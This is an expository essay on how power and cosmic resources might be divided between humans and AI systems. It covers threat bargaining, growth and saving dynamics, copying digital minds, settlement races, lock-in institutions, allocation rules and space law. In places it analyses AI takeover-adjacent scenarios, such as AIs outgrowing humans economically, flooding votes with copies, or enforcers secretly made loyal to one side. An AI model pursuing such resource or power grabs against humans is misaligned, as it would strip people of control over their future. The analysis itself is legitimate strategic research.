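If a minority threatens to destroy everything, the majority might not believe it, because the minority would lose everything too. The minority could make the threat more credible by building a machine that would carry it out automatically, or it might have goals for which destruction was hardly a loss. The majority could commit to never giving in, since giving in would encourage other minorities to make similar threats. But if both sides commit before learning what the other has done, they could destroy what they both want.

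Whoever makes the threat also needs the means to carry it out. A small group might be able to ruin a civilisation confined to one planet or solar system, but ruining one spread over billions of galaxies would be much harder, unless physics allows something like vacuum decay. Such threats are therefore likely to be most powerful before most of the resources have been settled.

Wei Dai's button game shows how a willingness to risk destruction can help a player even if nobody takes the risk. The game has two players, A and B, and three possible outcomes: A wins, B wins, or both lose. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a joint loss at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0.

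A moves first and can surrender, press a button, or pass. If A surrenders, B wins. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, while passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing. A can work this out in advance, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. It expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and gets 2 for certain from surrendering, so A surrenders and B wins.

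A could have copied B's willingness to press, and the button would have worked equally well for it, but A cared more about avoiding a joint loss. Moving second wouldn't have helped A. If B moved first, it would press, because otherwise A would pass and leave B with only an even chance. B's press would leave A with an expected payoff of 1.2, less than it gets by surrendering.

The game violates the unit-sum assumption of Taylor's theorem, since the payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. If the total were fixed, any outcome bad for A would be equally good for B, so B would gain from an outcome A feared only if B also wanted that outcome for itself. Wei Dai adds that easy negotiation doesn't remove the more cautious player's disadvantage. The players in his game avoid the risky action and reach an efficient outcome, but the more cautious one still loses.

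The result depends on how much A values B's victory. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, so it surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8, which is 60% of the value it places on its own. In A's position, people who thought a universe full of paperclips was worthless would not surrender, but people who mainly wanted comfortable lives and trusted a victorious AI to provide them might well.

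## Whether resource shares last

A party can also gain on its rival by growing faster, without fighting or threatening anyone. If everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, shares never change. But suppose one party starts with 1% of all wealth and grows by 4% a year, while another starts with 99% and grows by 3%. They draw level after about 475 years, and after another 475 the first party has 99%.

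Nobody can grow at these rates forever. In the first 475 years, the larger party's wealth grows more than a millionfold, which is about 20 doublings. If wealth is proportional to energy use, the solar system's energy allows about 44 doublings, so the smaller party has time to catch up. If the smaller party grew by 3.5% a year instead of 4%, it would need about 950 years. The larger party's wealth would double 40 times in that time, and the two would be close to using all of the sun's output when they drew level.

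After that, parties could grow only by settling other stars, and they could spread no faster than light. If settlements spread outward in a sphere at a constant speed, the volume they occupy is proportional to the cube of the time since they began. That volume grows by about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years, and by 0.0003% a year after a million years. Saving would therefore change shares mostly in the early centuries. Later, a patient party would gain mainly by buying from impatient owners.

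### Patience when machines do the work

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right about an automated future.

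Until now, capital has needed workers. A third hammer adds little if there are only two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, each unit earns less and labour becomes more valuable. This has limited how much inequality could grow through saving alone. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, finding that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But robots that need no workers stay useful as they multiply. Capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, could then approach 100%.

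Incomes would start out very unequal, because wealth already is. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for American wealth and probably well over 0.9 for ownership of public companies. The highest figure on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

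If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would stay at its new level. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising, because the rich can invest in fast-growing private companies that small investors can't. Today, founders who start with little sometimes become richer than people with old fortunes, but that would stop once the entrepreneurs were machines that somebody owned.

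Attitudes to risk would also matter. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but after ten bets the investor has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. Staking half each time also leads to ruin, but more slowly. Staking a fifth, as a formula called the Kelly rule recommends, makes wealth grow by about 2% per bet in the long run, the fastest rate possible. Trammell and Patel point out that if savings rates and opportunities are equal, investors who follow something close to this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

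Trammell and Patel conclude that people who start out rich, save almost everything, take the right amount of risk and can stop their heirs from spending the money would end up owning the world. Frank Ramsey suggested something similar in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which the thrifty end up with all the capital and everyone else lives at subsistence level. Trammell and Patel are writing about human owners, but an AI system that owned property and had no wish to spend it would meet every condition except starting out rich.

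The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that they jump to an extreme case. Capital's share could rise to 70% or 80% and stop there. For labour's share to fall to zero, either people must be no better than machines at anything, even in relative terms, or capital must keep growing faster than labour without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on one more machine to stay above the cost of owning it, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers require a 3% return, each additional machine has to earn 33% a year.

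At technological maturity, machines would no longer become obsolete, because no better models would replace them. But the supply of energy and matter would still be limited, so returns on additional machines would eventually fall. This would shift income from the owners of machines to the owners of the energy and matter that machines need, and would do little to help workers. Trammell and Patel also predict this shift. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel expect this share to rise to 100% as technology approaches its limits. A patient saver who owned only robots would therefore have to exchange them for energy and matter at some point.

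This also affects whether a government could hold shares steady. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht replies that savers would respond by building less capital, which would lower wages for as long as people still worked. Taxing the owners of stars wouldn't reduce the number of stars, so this objection mostly disappears at maturity. In the opening example, an annual tax of just under 1% on the faster-growing party's wealth would keep the shares where they started, as long as the government spent the proceeds. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks it quite likely that voters would impose heavy taxes rather than accept an immortal class of unemployed plutocrats. But a tax works only if someone can collect it, and Trammell and Patel warn that owners could move their capital abroad or into space, and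 that a country that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

### Parties that spend on the present

Wealth gives a party influence over the future only if the party uses it for that. Paul Christiano therefore suggests comparing only the resources that each side devotes to long-run aims. If humans own 90% of all resources but set aside a tenth of their share for the distant future, they devote 9% of the total to it, while an AI that owns the other 10% and saves all of it devotes 10%.

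In the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano calls this a one-time advantage for the AI, because once each side has set aside its long-run fund, the funds can grow at the same rate. Wei Dai answers that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's value, particularly if people would have cared more about the long run after thinking about it longer. Christiano shares some of this concern and worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

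The loss happens only once if people keep the two funds separate. If they spend part of their returns every year, their holdings grow more slowly every year. If returns are 4% and a party with 99% of resources spends a quarter of its returns, its holdings grow at 3% a year. A party that starts with 1% and reinvests everything would catch up in about 475 years.

Humans could live well on far less than that, since keeping 10 billion people comfortable would take only a tiny part of one star's output. The danger comes from wants that grow with wealth, such as the desire for ever larger populations or grander monuments. In a talk on competition after AI has replaced human labour, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake, could outcompete values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering. People with gentler values could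 keep up by saving now and enjoying the results later, but only if they were willing to wait for as long as their rivals kept growing.

### Growth that favours the leader

Saving can help a small party catch up, but some kinds of growth would leave it further behind. Tom Davidson describes one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. He argues that growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, although he notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

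In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is kY, where Y is its output and k is a constant. Starting from output Y0, it produces

Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

after time t. Take k = 0.01, with one country starting at 8 and another at 1. The larger one starts by growing at 8% a year and the smaller at 1%. After 10 years, they produce 40 and 1.11, a ratio of 36 to 1. After 12 years, they produce 200 and 1.14, and the ratio is about 176 to 1. Six months later, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so physical limits must stop the process before then.

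With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at 8 to 1. If humans and AI systems had separate economies that grew as Davidson describes, whichever side produced more at the start would account for a growing share of total production. This would favour humans if they still controlled most production when the acceleration began.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. A country with 25% of world output couldn't outgrow the others if they formed a bloc with the remaining 75%, so it would need more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. Breaking off trade would reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. But if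 everyone's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still be ahead, and in an economy that doubled every few weeks it would soon recover.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a much better objection. The leader has to invent technology that others can then copy, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would help them. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, as might a bloc of allies against its rivals.

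Allies might hesitate, though. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who joins the first group risks being left out of the second. Davidson doesn't think this would always stop them, because a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the group together.

A single company might also come to own more productive capital than the rest of the world. Davidson estimates the rest of the world's at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of self-replicating equipment and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He thinks this is unlikely, because the company would need a near-monopoly on advanced AI and a government that didn't intervene. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems acting for themselves, if they could keep control of the equipment.

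A lead in output wouldn't necessarily last, because others would catch up by copying once the leader reached the limits of technology. But if the leader had used its lead to take most of the energy and matter in the solar system, its rivals would have the same designs and far fewer resources. For the proportional view, this is the most important part of Davidson's argument, because even if resource shares decide power once technology matures, a temporary advantage in design could already have decided the shares.

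### Copying and population growth

Digital minds could also multiply much faster than humans. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy of whole brain emulations. Suppose an emulation costs 1 unit a year to run and earns 5. Anyone who makes another copy gains 4 units a year, so people keep making them. The copies compete for work, and wages fall. When wages get close to 1, making another copy is no longer profitable, and the population grows only as fast as the supply of hardware. Hanson thinks such an economy might double every month or so.

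A human worker couldn't live on an emulation's wages, because food and housing cost far more than an emulation's electricity. Humans who owned property could live on the income from it, like the retirees in Hanson's argument about law, because emulations would need hardware, energy and land. Humans without property would depend on charity, insurance or the state.

Copying doesn't create energy or matter, so a group that copies itself doesn't automatically get a larger share of resources. Emulations that earn only what they cost to run have nothing left to save. But copying pays well in the early years, when wages are still above running costs. A group that refused to copy itself would miss those profits unless it invested in other people's copies.

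Population size matters much more if society divides anything equally among its members. A million emulations that doubled every month would outnumber 10 billion humans within 14 months. After two years, humans would be about 0.06% of the population. If every person and every copy had one vote or received the same basic income, humans would have almost no influence over the government and would receive almost none of the payments. Alexander similarly argues that a state that pays everyone an income would have to limit how many children each person could have.

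Trammell and Patel point out that patient savers end up owning almost everything if there is no redistribution, but that a permanent cap on inequality could leave most wealth with whoever has the most descendants. A government could avoid this by giving each group a fixed total to divide among its members, so that a group that grew would have less per person.

Large families break up human fortunes too. Alexander notes that if a tycoon has four children, and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. He doubts this would make much difference in the end, since some rich people would choose not to divide their wealth. Dividing a fortune also leaves the family's total wealth unchanged, and the balance between humans and AI depends on that total.

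### The race for unclaimed resources

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and nobody uses most of the rest. Davidson isn't sure whether a country with 60% of world output would end up with 60% of the solar system or nearly all of it. The answer could depend on how quickly industry in space can reproduce itself. Suppose two parties start with equipment in a ratio of 60 to 40, and each doubles its equipment every month until no material is left. If they start together, they finish with 60% and 40% of the material. If the larger party starts four months earlier, it gets 96%. If equipment doubled every year instead, the same head start would give it about 65%.

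A head start matters much less over very long distances. Ignoring the expansion of space, a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 10 million years after a light signal sent at the same time. At 99.9%, it would arrive only a million years after the signal. A rival with the faster ship could leave 9 million years later and still get there first. Its ship would need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram. If the destination were a star 10 light-years away, the same rival would arrive second if it left one year late.

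The need for speed drives the wasteful race that Wei Dai borrowed from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson considers settlers who can't travel faster than light and answer to no authority. They stop at a star system, use its resources to build new ships, and move on. They differ in how long they stay, how many ships they launch and how fast the ships go. After many rounds, the settlers at the frontier are descended from those whose choices got their ships there first. Frontier settlers would therefore come to put expansion ahead of almost everything else, including preserving the places they pass through, even if nobody wanted this result.

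On Hanson's argument, a party that owned most of the solar system could still end up with a small part of the universe if it launched slow ships or stopped to make good use of each star. But the gains from extra speed shrink as ships approach the speed of light, as Wei Dai's critics pointed out. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of the speed of light takes over three times as much energy per kilogram and saves only about 900,000 years on a billion-light-year journey. If fast launches take as few resources as Greenblatt suspects, nobody would have to burn much to keep up. Rivals that agreed on who owned what before they left would have even less reason to race.

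### Settlements that nobody can govern

Owning a distant galaxy also means little if its settlers stop acting for the party that sent them. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines how both physics and law limit a state's authority over other star systems. Long delays make distant agents hard to replace or punish. If settlers 1,000 light-years away broke an agreement, a fleet sent in response at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 2,100 years after the breach.

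Even a small risk of defection adds up over very long periods. If each settlement had a 1% chance of changing sides every million years, about 37% would still be loyal after 100 million years, and about one in 23,000 after a billion. A party could lose almost all of its share through defection alone.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes enforcing rules with a superintelligent AI placed on every probe before launch. The AI would watch for violations, because a distant government can't easily punish an aggressor afterwards. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Everyone would have to trust the AI, and the rules would have to be right from the start, because changing them from a distance would be as slow as punishing an aggressor.

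The expansion of the universe makes this harder. If we measure distance by how far away galaxies are today, light that leaves now can reach only those within about 16.5 billion light-years, however long it travels. A message that has to make a round trip can reach only half as far, about 8.2 billion light-years. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the region we could reach is too far away for settlers ever to report back.

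The expansion of the universe would also eventually protect the shares of parties that held different groups of galaxies. Gravity holds some galaxies together in groups, such as the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours. The distances between separate groups will in time double about every 12 billion years, and after roughly 100 billion years, nothing that leaves one group will be able to reach another. Parties in different groups could then no longer attack, buy from or outgrow each other, so their shares of matter would be fixed. Parties within the same group could still compete. Before the groups separated, all parties would have several times the present age of the universe in which to gain or lose territory.

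### Institutions that could hold shares in place

Whether an agreement could last that long depends on institutions as well as physics. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and successors interpret the rules differently. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this cause of change. They think an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

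The institution would first need an exact record of its goals. Digital storage makes this fairly easy, because errors in one copy can be corrected from the others. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each check, and errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong in about three of every trillion checks. With seven copies, this falls to about 4 in 10^23.

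The institution would also need minds that could apply those goals to situations nobody had foreseen. It could store AI systems that understood the goals and regularly restart them from the original version, or use the original version to judge what later ones had done. But if alignment had failed and the original systems did not have the intended goals, the institution would preserve the wrong goals just as reliably.

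Finally, there might be nobody strong enough to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's economic and military powers might set it up together and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that this will be technically possible, but don't claim that it will happen or would be good.

An institution of this kind could preserve shares as well as values. If humans and AIs agreed to divide the reachable universe 60 to 40, they could jointly build enforcers to apply the agreement everywhere. Each side would need to be confident that the other hadn't secretly made the enforcers loyal to itself. Humans would probably find this harder, because the enforcers' minds would be more capable than their own. For most of the territory, they would also have to finish inspecting the enforcers before the ships left.

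## How cosmic resources might be divided

Enforcers that could maintain an agreed division of resources for billions of years would preserve a bad division as reliably as a good one. Whether a division is good depends partly on what determines power. If power depends on control of resources, whoever divides the resources also decides how power is distributed, perhaps permanently.

On either of the two rival views, a generous share of resources might not protect anyone. If AI systems get 100 times as much from each unit of resources as humans do, humans would need about 99% of the total just to match them, so they might do better to bargain for the AIs' designs than for more galaxies. And if people couldn't inspect and dismiss the agents running their galaxies, it would hardly matter how many they owned.

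### How much there is to divide

Estimates of the number of galaxies within reach run from about 100 million to nearly 20 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that probes leaving now could reach 116 million galaxies if they coasted at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. Slower probes reach fewer because the expansion of space carries more galaxies out of range first. The expansion also gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes.

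*The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), calculates that light sent from here today could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away. The region within that distance contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can now see, and it loses about three each year. Its volume shrinks by one part in 5.5 billion a year, so a loss of three galaxies implies that it contains roughly 17 billion.

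That is about four times Armstrong and Sandberg's highest figure, for two reasons. Their fastest probes reach about 13.3 billion light-years, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, Ord's region has 1.9 times the volume of theirs. They also assume fewer galaxies in the same volume. They count 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, as does *A Map of the Universe*, while Ord's figures imply about 390 billion, presumably because he includes fainter ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an intermediate figure of about 10 billion reachable galaxies.

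An equal split of 4 billion galaxies among 8 billion people would give each person half a galaxy. Under Ord's figures, each person would get about two. If expansion were limited to half the speed of light, about 70 people would share each galaxy.

Stars are a better unit than galaxies, since a faint galaxy may contain very few stars. According to *A Map of the Universe*, a light signal sent now will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, or 250 billion for each person alive.

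All these estimates assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. Without the acceleration, a patient civilisation might reach far more of the universe.

### Limited wants and linear values

People need only limited resources, far less than a galaxy, to satisfy their wants for food, health, a home and a long life. But some values are linear, meaning that they are satisfied in direct proportion to the resources available. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible can do twice as much with two galaxies as with one, and so can an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

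Economists often use a logarithm to represent wants that become easier to satisfy as people get richer. Each doubling of resources then adds the same amount of value, so a billionaire gains no more from a second billion than a person with $1,000 gains from a second thousand. Suppose the total to be divided is 10^30 times what a party has now. This is a cautious figure, because the sun alone gives off about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as humanity uses, and there are around 10^21 stars within reach. If we measure value from what the party has today, a share s is worth

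ln(s × 10^30) / ln(10^30)

of what it would be worth to own everything. With linear values, the share is worth simply s.

| Share of all resources | Value to a party with logarithmic values | Value to a party with linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 87% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 93% | 1% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 1% share is worth 94% as much as a 50% share to the party with logarithmic values, but only 2% as much to the party with linear values.

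This difference makes a bargain possible. If humans mostly want good lives and an AI wants paperclips, humans could take 1% of the resources and leave the AI the rest. Humans would get 93% of the value they could have hoped for, and the AI would get 99%. An even split would be worth 99% to humans but 50% to the AI. Raising the human share from 1% to 2% adds about one percentage point of value for humans and takes one from the AI. Beyond that, the AI loses more from each increase than humans gain, at least on this way of measuring.

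Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose a similar bargain with an even smaller human share. It involves "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. For someone who wanted the greatest total well-being, giving these minds 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01% would be 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might also find this split at least 90% as good as keeping everything. The logarithmic formula gives 87%, so their guess is reasonable. Humans would end up in much the same position as in the future Nesov expects, but by agreement rather than at the mercy of AIs.

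The bargain depends on at least one side having limited wants. If two parties have linear values and want different things from the same matter, each galaxy that goes to one is lost to the other. They could still trade if they cared about different galaxies. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that people who want the greatest total well-being don't mind where or when it occurs. They could take distant galaxies and wait, leaving the nearby ones to people who want results sooner.

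Drexler uses the same logic in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* to argue that abundance reduces the motive for conflict. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two parties each own half of all resources and value them logarithmically. If the total grows by half, either party gains almost two and a half times as much over its current position by taking 90% as by taking 50%. If the total grows a thousandfold, it gains only about 9% more by taking 90%. A party that could have half by agreement would then benefit from fighting for 90% only if it had at least a 92% chance of winning, even if defeat left it no worse off than today.

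Drexler thinks a plain logarithmic utility function may exaggerate greed. It implies that someone with $100,000 a year would care as much about going from $100 million to $200 million as about doubling their income, and most people wouldn't. But he adds that the parties have to see the whole expansion as one decision. If they bargained separately over each 10% increase in resources, each round would look much like a fight over a fixed stock.

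He also admits that the argument works less well for people who want status or power over others, which depend on relative position. This is a serious limitation if power follows resources. Humans with 1% of the resources might live almost as well as they could wish, but they would have only 1/99 as much power as everyone else combined. They would depend on the others to keep the bargain, unless defence were as easy as Drexler believes. People who would be content with 1% therefore have a reason to ask for more, as insurance.

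### Five rules and the problem of copies

An equal share for every person is the simplest rule, but digital minds could take nearly everything by copying themselves. Equal votes and a basic income have the same weakness.

Giving resources to whoever would benefit most might be even worse for humans than dividing them equally. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

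Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules we would accept if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit the number. Before having each child, parents might have to put up enough money to support it, or apply for one of a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates.

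Splitting one person's vote or galaxy among their copies removes the incentive to make copies for political gain. But each of a thousand copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, even though each might be as much a person as the original and none chose to be created. Humans could also gain an advantage by having children if each child received a full share while copies had to split one.

A government could avoid both problems by listing everybody alive on a certain date and giving each of them a permanent share. Their descendants, biological or digital, would have to divide what they inherited. Parties might rush to copy themselves before the deadline, so the date would have to come before large-scale copying was possible. A date that early could exclude nearly all digital minds, however strong their moral claims.

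Dividing space in proportion to existing wealth makes copying useless, at least at first, because new copies own nothing. But it also preserves present inequality. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of humanity owned 2% of the world's wealth and the richest tenth owned 76%. With 4 billion galaxies, people in the poorer half would average a fiftieth of a galaxy each, which is still around 2 billion stars, while those in the richest tenth would average almost four galaxies. The date of the division also matters, because if it came after AI had taken over most work, most of space would go to whoever owned the AI, or to the AIs themselves if they could own property.

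If resources belong to whoever claims them first, parties gain by having their machines copy themselves, because each new machine can claim territory and build more machines. The rule also favours whoever is slightly ahead. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a swarm of solar collectors around the sun could power a launch to every reachable galaxy with at most six hours of the sun's output, using replicating machines of 30 grams each. A single party with such a swarm could therefore send machines to claim all of those galaxies before its rivals launched anything. Forethought expects the initial allocation of stars to be permanent, because star systems seem easier to defend than to attack.

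It is also hard to see why arriving first should give a party a right to so much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has only wasted the juice. Landing a 30-gram machine in a galaxy seems no better a basis for owning the galaxy.

A cap on each party's share would prevent any one party from taking everything. If the cap were 10%, the others would together have at least nine times as much as any one party. On the proportional view, this would be a strong protection, provided the others could act together. But a party could get around the cap by splitting into ten copies with the same aims, each claiming 10%.

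Competition authorities face a milder form of this problem when one owner controls several companies. They can look for the common owner, but copies might coordinate perfectly without one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving related copies shared rights and responsibilities, since two copies may be more alike than one person is at different ages. A cap would then apply to the whole group. But caps wouldn't settle how resources are split between humans and AI. If humans counted as one party under a 10% cap, nine unrelated groups of AIs could own the other 90%.

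Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively propose minimums. At the least, everybody should have a fantastically good life. More ambitiously, each person should have a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, or about 2 million stars. Most ambitiously, existing humanity should control a substantial fraction of the total, such as 10%, spread widely among people.

These floors differ much more in the power they would give humanity than in the comfort they would provide. A person with 2 million stars might hardly notice in daily life if they had more. But if all 8 billion people got a quadrillionth each, humanity would own 0.0008% of everything, and on the proportional view the owners of the rest would be 125,000 times as powerful. If humanity owned 10%, the ratio would be only 9 to 1.

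People could also postpone the division, since they would lose little by waiting. At the rate of loss Ord gives in *The precipice* (2020), somebody entitled to half a galaxy, or 50 billion stars, would lose ten stars a year. The loss stays that small only if nobody uses the delay to seize territory, which requires an agreement and someone able to enforce it. If the division were left to a future vote, each party would also have a reason to fill the electorate with copies of itself in the meantime, so the parties would need to decide who could vote before they agreed to wait.

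Another reason to settle some things early is that a party gains nothing from sharing once it is sure to win. Suppose two parties with logarithmic values each have an even chance of ending up with all resources. An agreement to split them evenly is worth 99% of the maximum to each, while the gamble is worth about 50%, so both should want to agree. If one party later becomes sure to win, keeping the agreement means giving up only 1% of the maximum if its values are logarithmic, but half if they are linear. Forethought argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI starts to improve very rapidly. People could decide early who votes and what the minimum shares are, and leave the rest until they knew more about what they wanted.

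### Minds that gain more from each unit

None of the five rules accounts for how much good a party can do with its share. A government trying to maximize well-being would give resources to whoever benefited most from them, and this might rarely be a human.

Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways a digital mind could get more well-being from the same resources. It could take fewer resources to house, or run fast enough to experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Its designers could remove boredom and the other mechanisms that cut human pleasures short. They could also give it a wish that takes no resources to grant, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Whether granting such a wish would count towards its well-being depends on what well-being is, but there are so many possible routes that at least one would probably work.

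The amount of well-being that a given quantity of resources can support could also depend on the size of the minds using them. If well-being grows more slowly with a mind's size than the resources needed to run it, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most well-being, while a few giant minds would be better if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

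A simple utilitarian would conclude that humans should hand over everything to AI and die out once they were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this, and many ethical theories reject it because people may keep what they own even when others could make better use of it. But nobody yet owns distant galaxies, so this argument from ownership is weaker for galaxies than for someone's house or savings.

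*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas. A single mind may have an unusually strong claim to resources because it benefits more from them, or many minds may together have a strong claim because there are so many. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because making copies share a vote addresses the number of minds but not a single mind that can turn a galaxy into a billion times as much well-being as a human could.

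Another approach would set shares by what each party could get in a negotiation. Super-beneficiaries would then have no advantage beyond their bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes very close to "might makes right". If power follows resources, this approach would also tend to reproduce the parties' initial holdings.

To protect a small human share, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want humans to keep it. This would give humans far more security than their own resources could, and that security would come from how the minds were designed, as the design view would predict. But it might be wrong to design minds to agree to an arrangement. People accept that parents teach children to respect institutions, but many would object to parents who used genetic engineering to ensure this. The plan also depends on getting the minds'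 values right and on the minds passing those values to their successors.

### From owning a share to controlling it

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing wealth once machines do most work. They argue that the proposals differ mainly in how much control over capital they give people, in addition to income from it. With philanthropy, people depend entirely on the goodwill of the rich. A universal basic income gives people money and, through their votes, some say over how the state taxes and regulates companies. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state also owns shares and can vote on how companies are run. "Universal basic capital" gives the shares to citizens, who keep their shareholder votes and dividends even if a company moves abroad.

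In the most extreme option, citizens would own particular machines and have a switch to redirect, shut down or destroy them. The purpose would be to give people something like the power to strike, once nobody needed their work. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

Some writers think weaker forms of control need not fail, since rich countries already support pensioners and others whose work the economy doesn't need. But this depends on enough powerful people continuing to cooperate.

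The possibility of copying AIs is another reason to prefer personal ownership to a basic income or a wealth fund. Copies would dilute a basic income, and they could take over a wealth fund if they had votes. People would keep the shares they already own, as long as the law protected property and nobody taxed it away to support the copies.

If space were divided equally, people might soon sell their shares. Half a galaxy that nobody can reach for a billion years is worth very little to someone who needs to pay the rent, so patient investors might buy most of space for a small price within a few years. Trammell and Ho note that widespread ownership may benefit everybody by making it harder for a few owners to dominate society, as some American founders thought widespread gun ownership would do. Individual sellers have no reason to consider this benefit. Trammell and Ho also mention that a government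 could restrict sales.

Shutdown switches would be of little use in distant galaxies because signals take so long to arrive. But they could give people leverage over the nearby mines, power stations and factories used to build the probes. People who wanted a say in how others used the rest of the universe would have to use that leverage before the probes launched.

### What present law leaves open

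Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from acquiring the Moon or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise those companies. The treaty also makes space free for all countries to explore and use, for the benefit of all, but it doesn't define how much any of them may use.

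The United States' Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens to own, use and sell resources they extract from an asteroid or elsewhere in space. The Act also states that the United States isn't thereby claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that more than 50 countries have since accepted. The signatories agree that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation. They also plan to set up temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should give notice and avoid interfering.

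The distinction between owning land and owning what comes out of it works well for a small mine, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy from each new batch of collectors to dig faster, finishing in about 31 years. Nobody would have to claim Mercury, but none of it would be left for anyone else. Lawyers could argue that this was appropriation by use, or that it was only large-scale mining.

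A party that surrounded the sun with collectors could take nearly all its energy without claiming to own the sun. The treaty requires a country to consult others before doing something that might interfere harmfully with their activities, which would surely include darkening the Earth. But it doesn't limit how much sunlight a country may collect, and it has no rule for dividing it.

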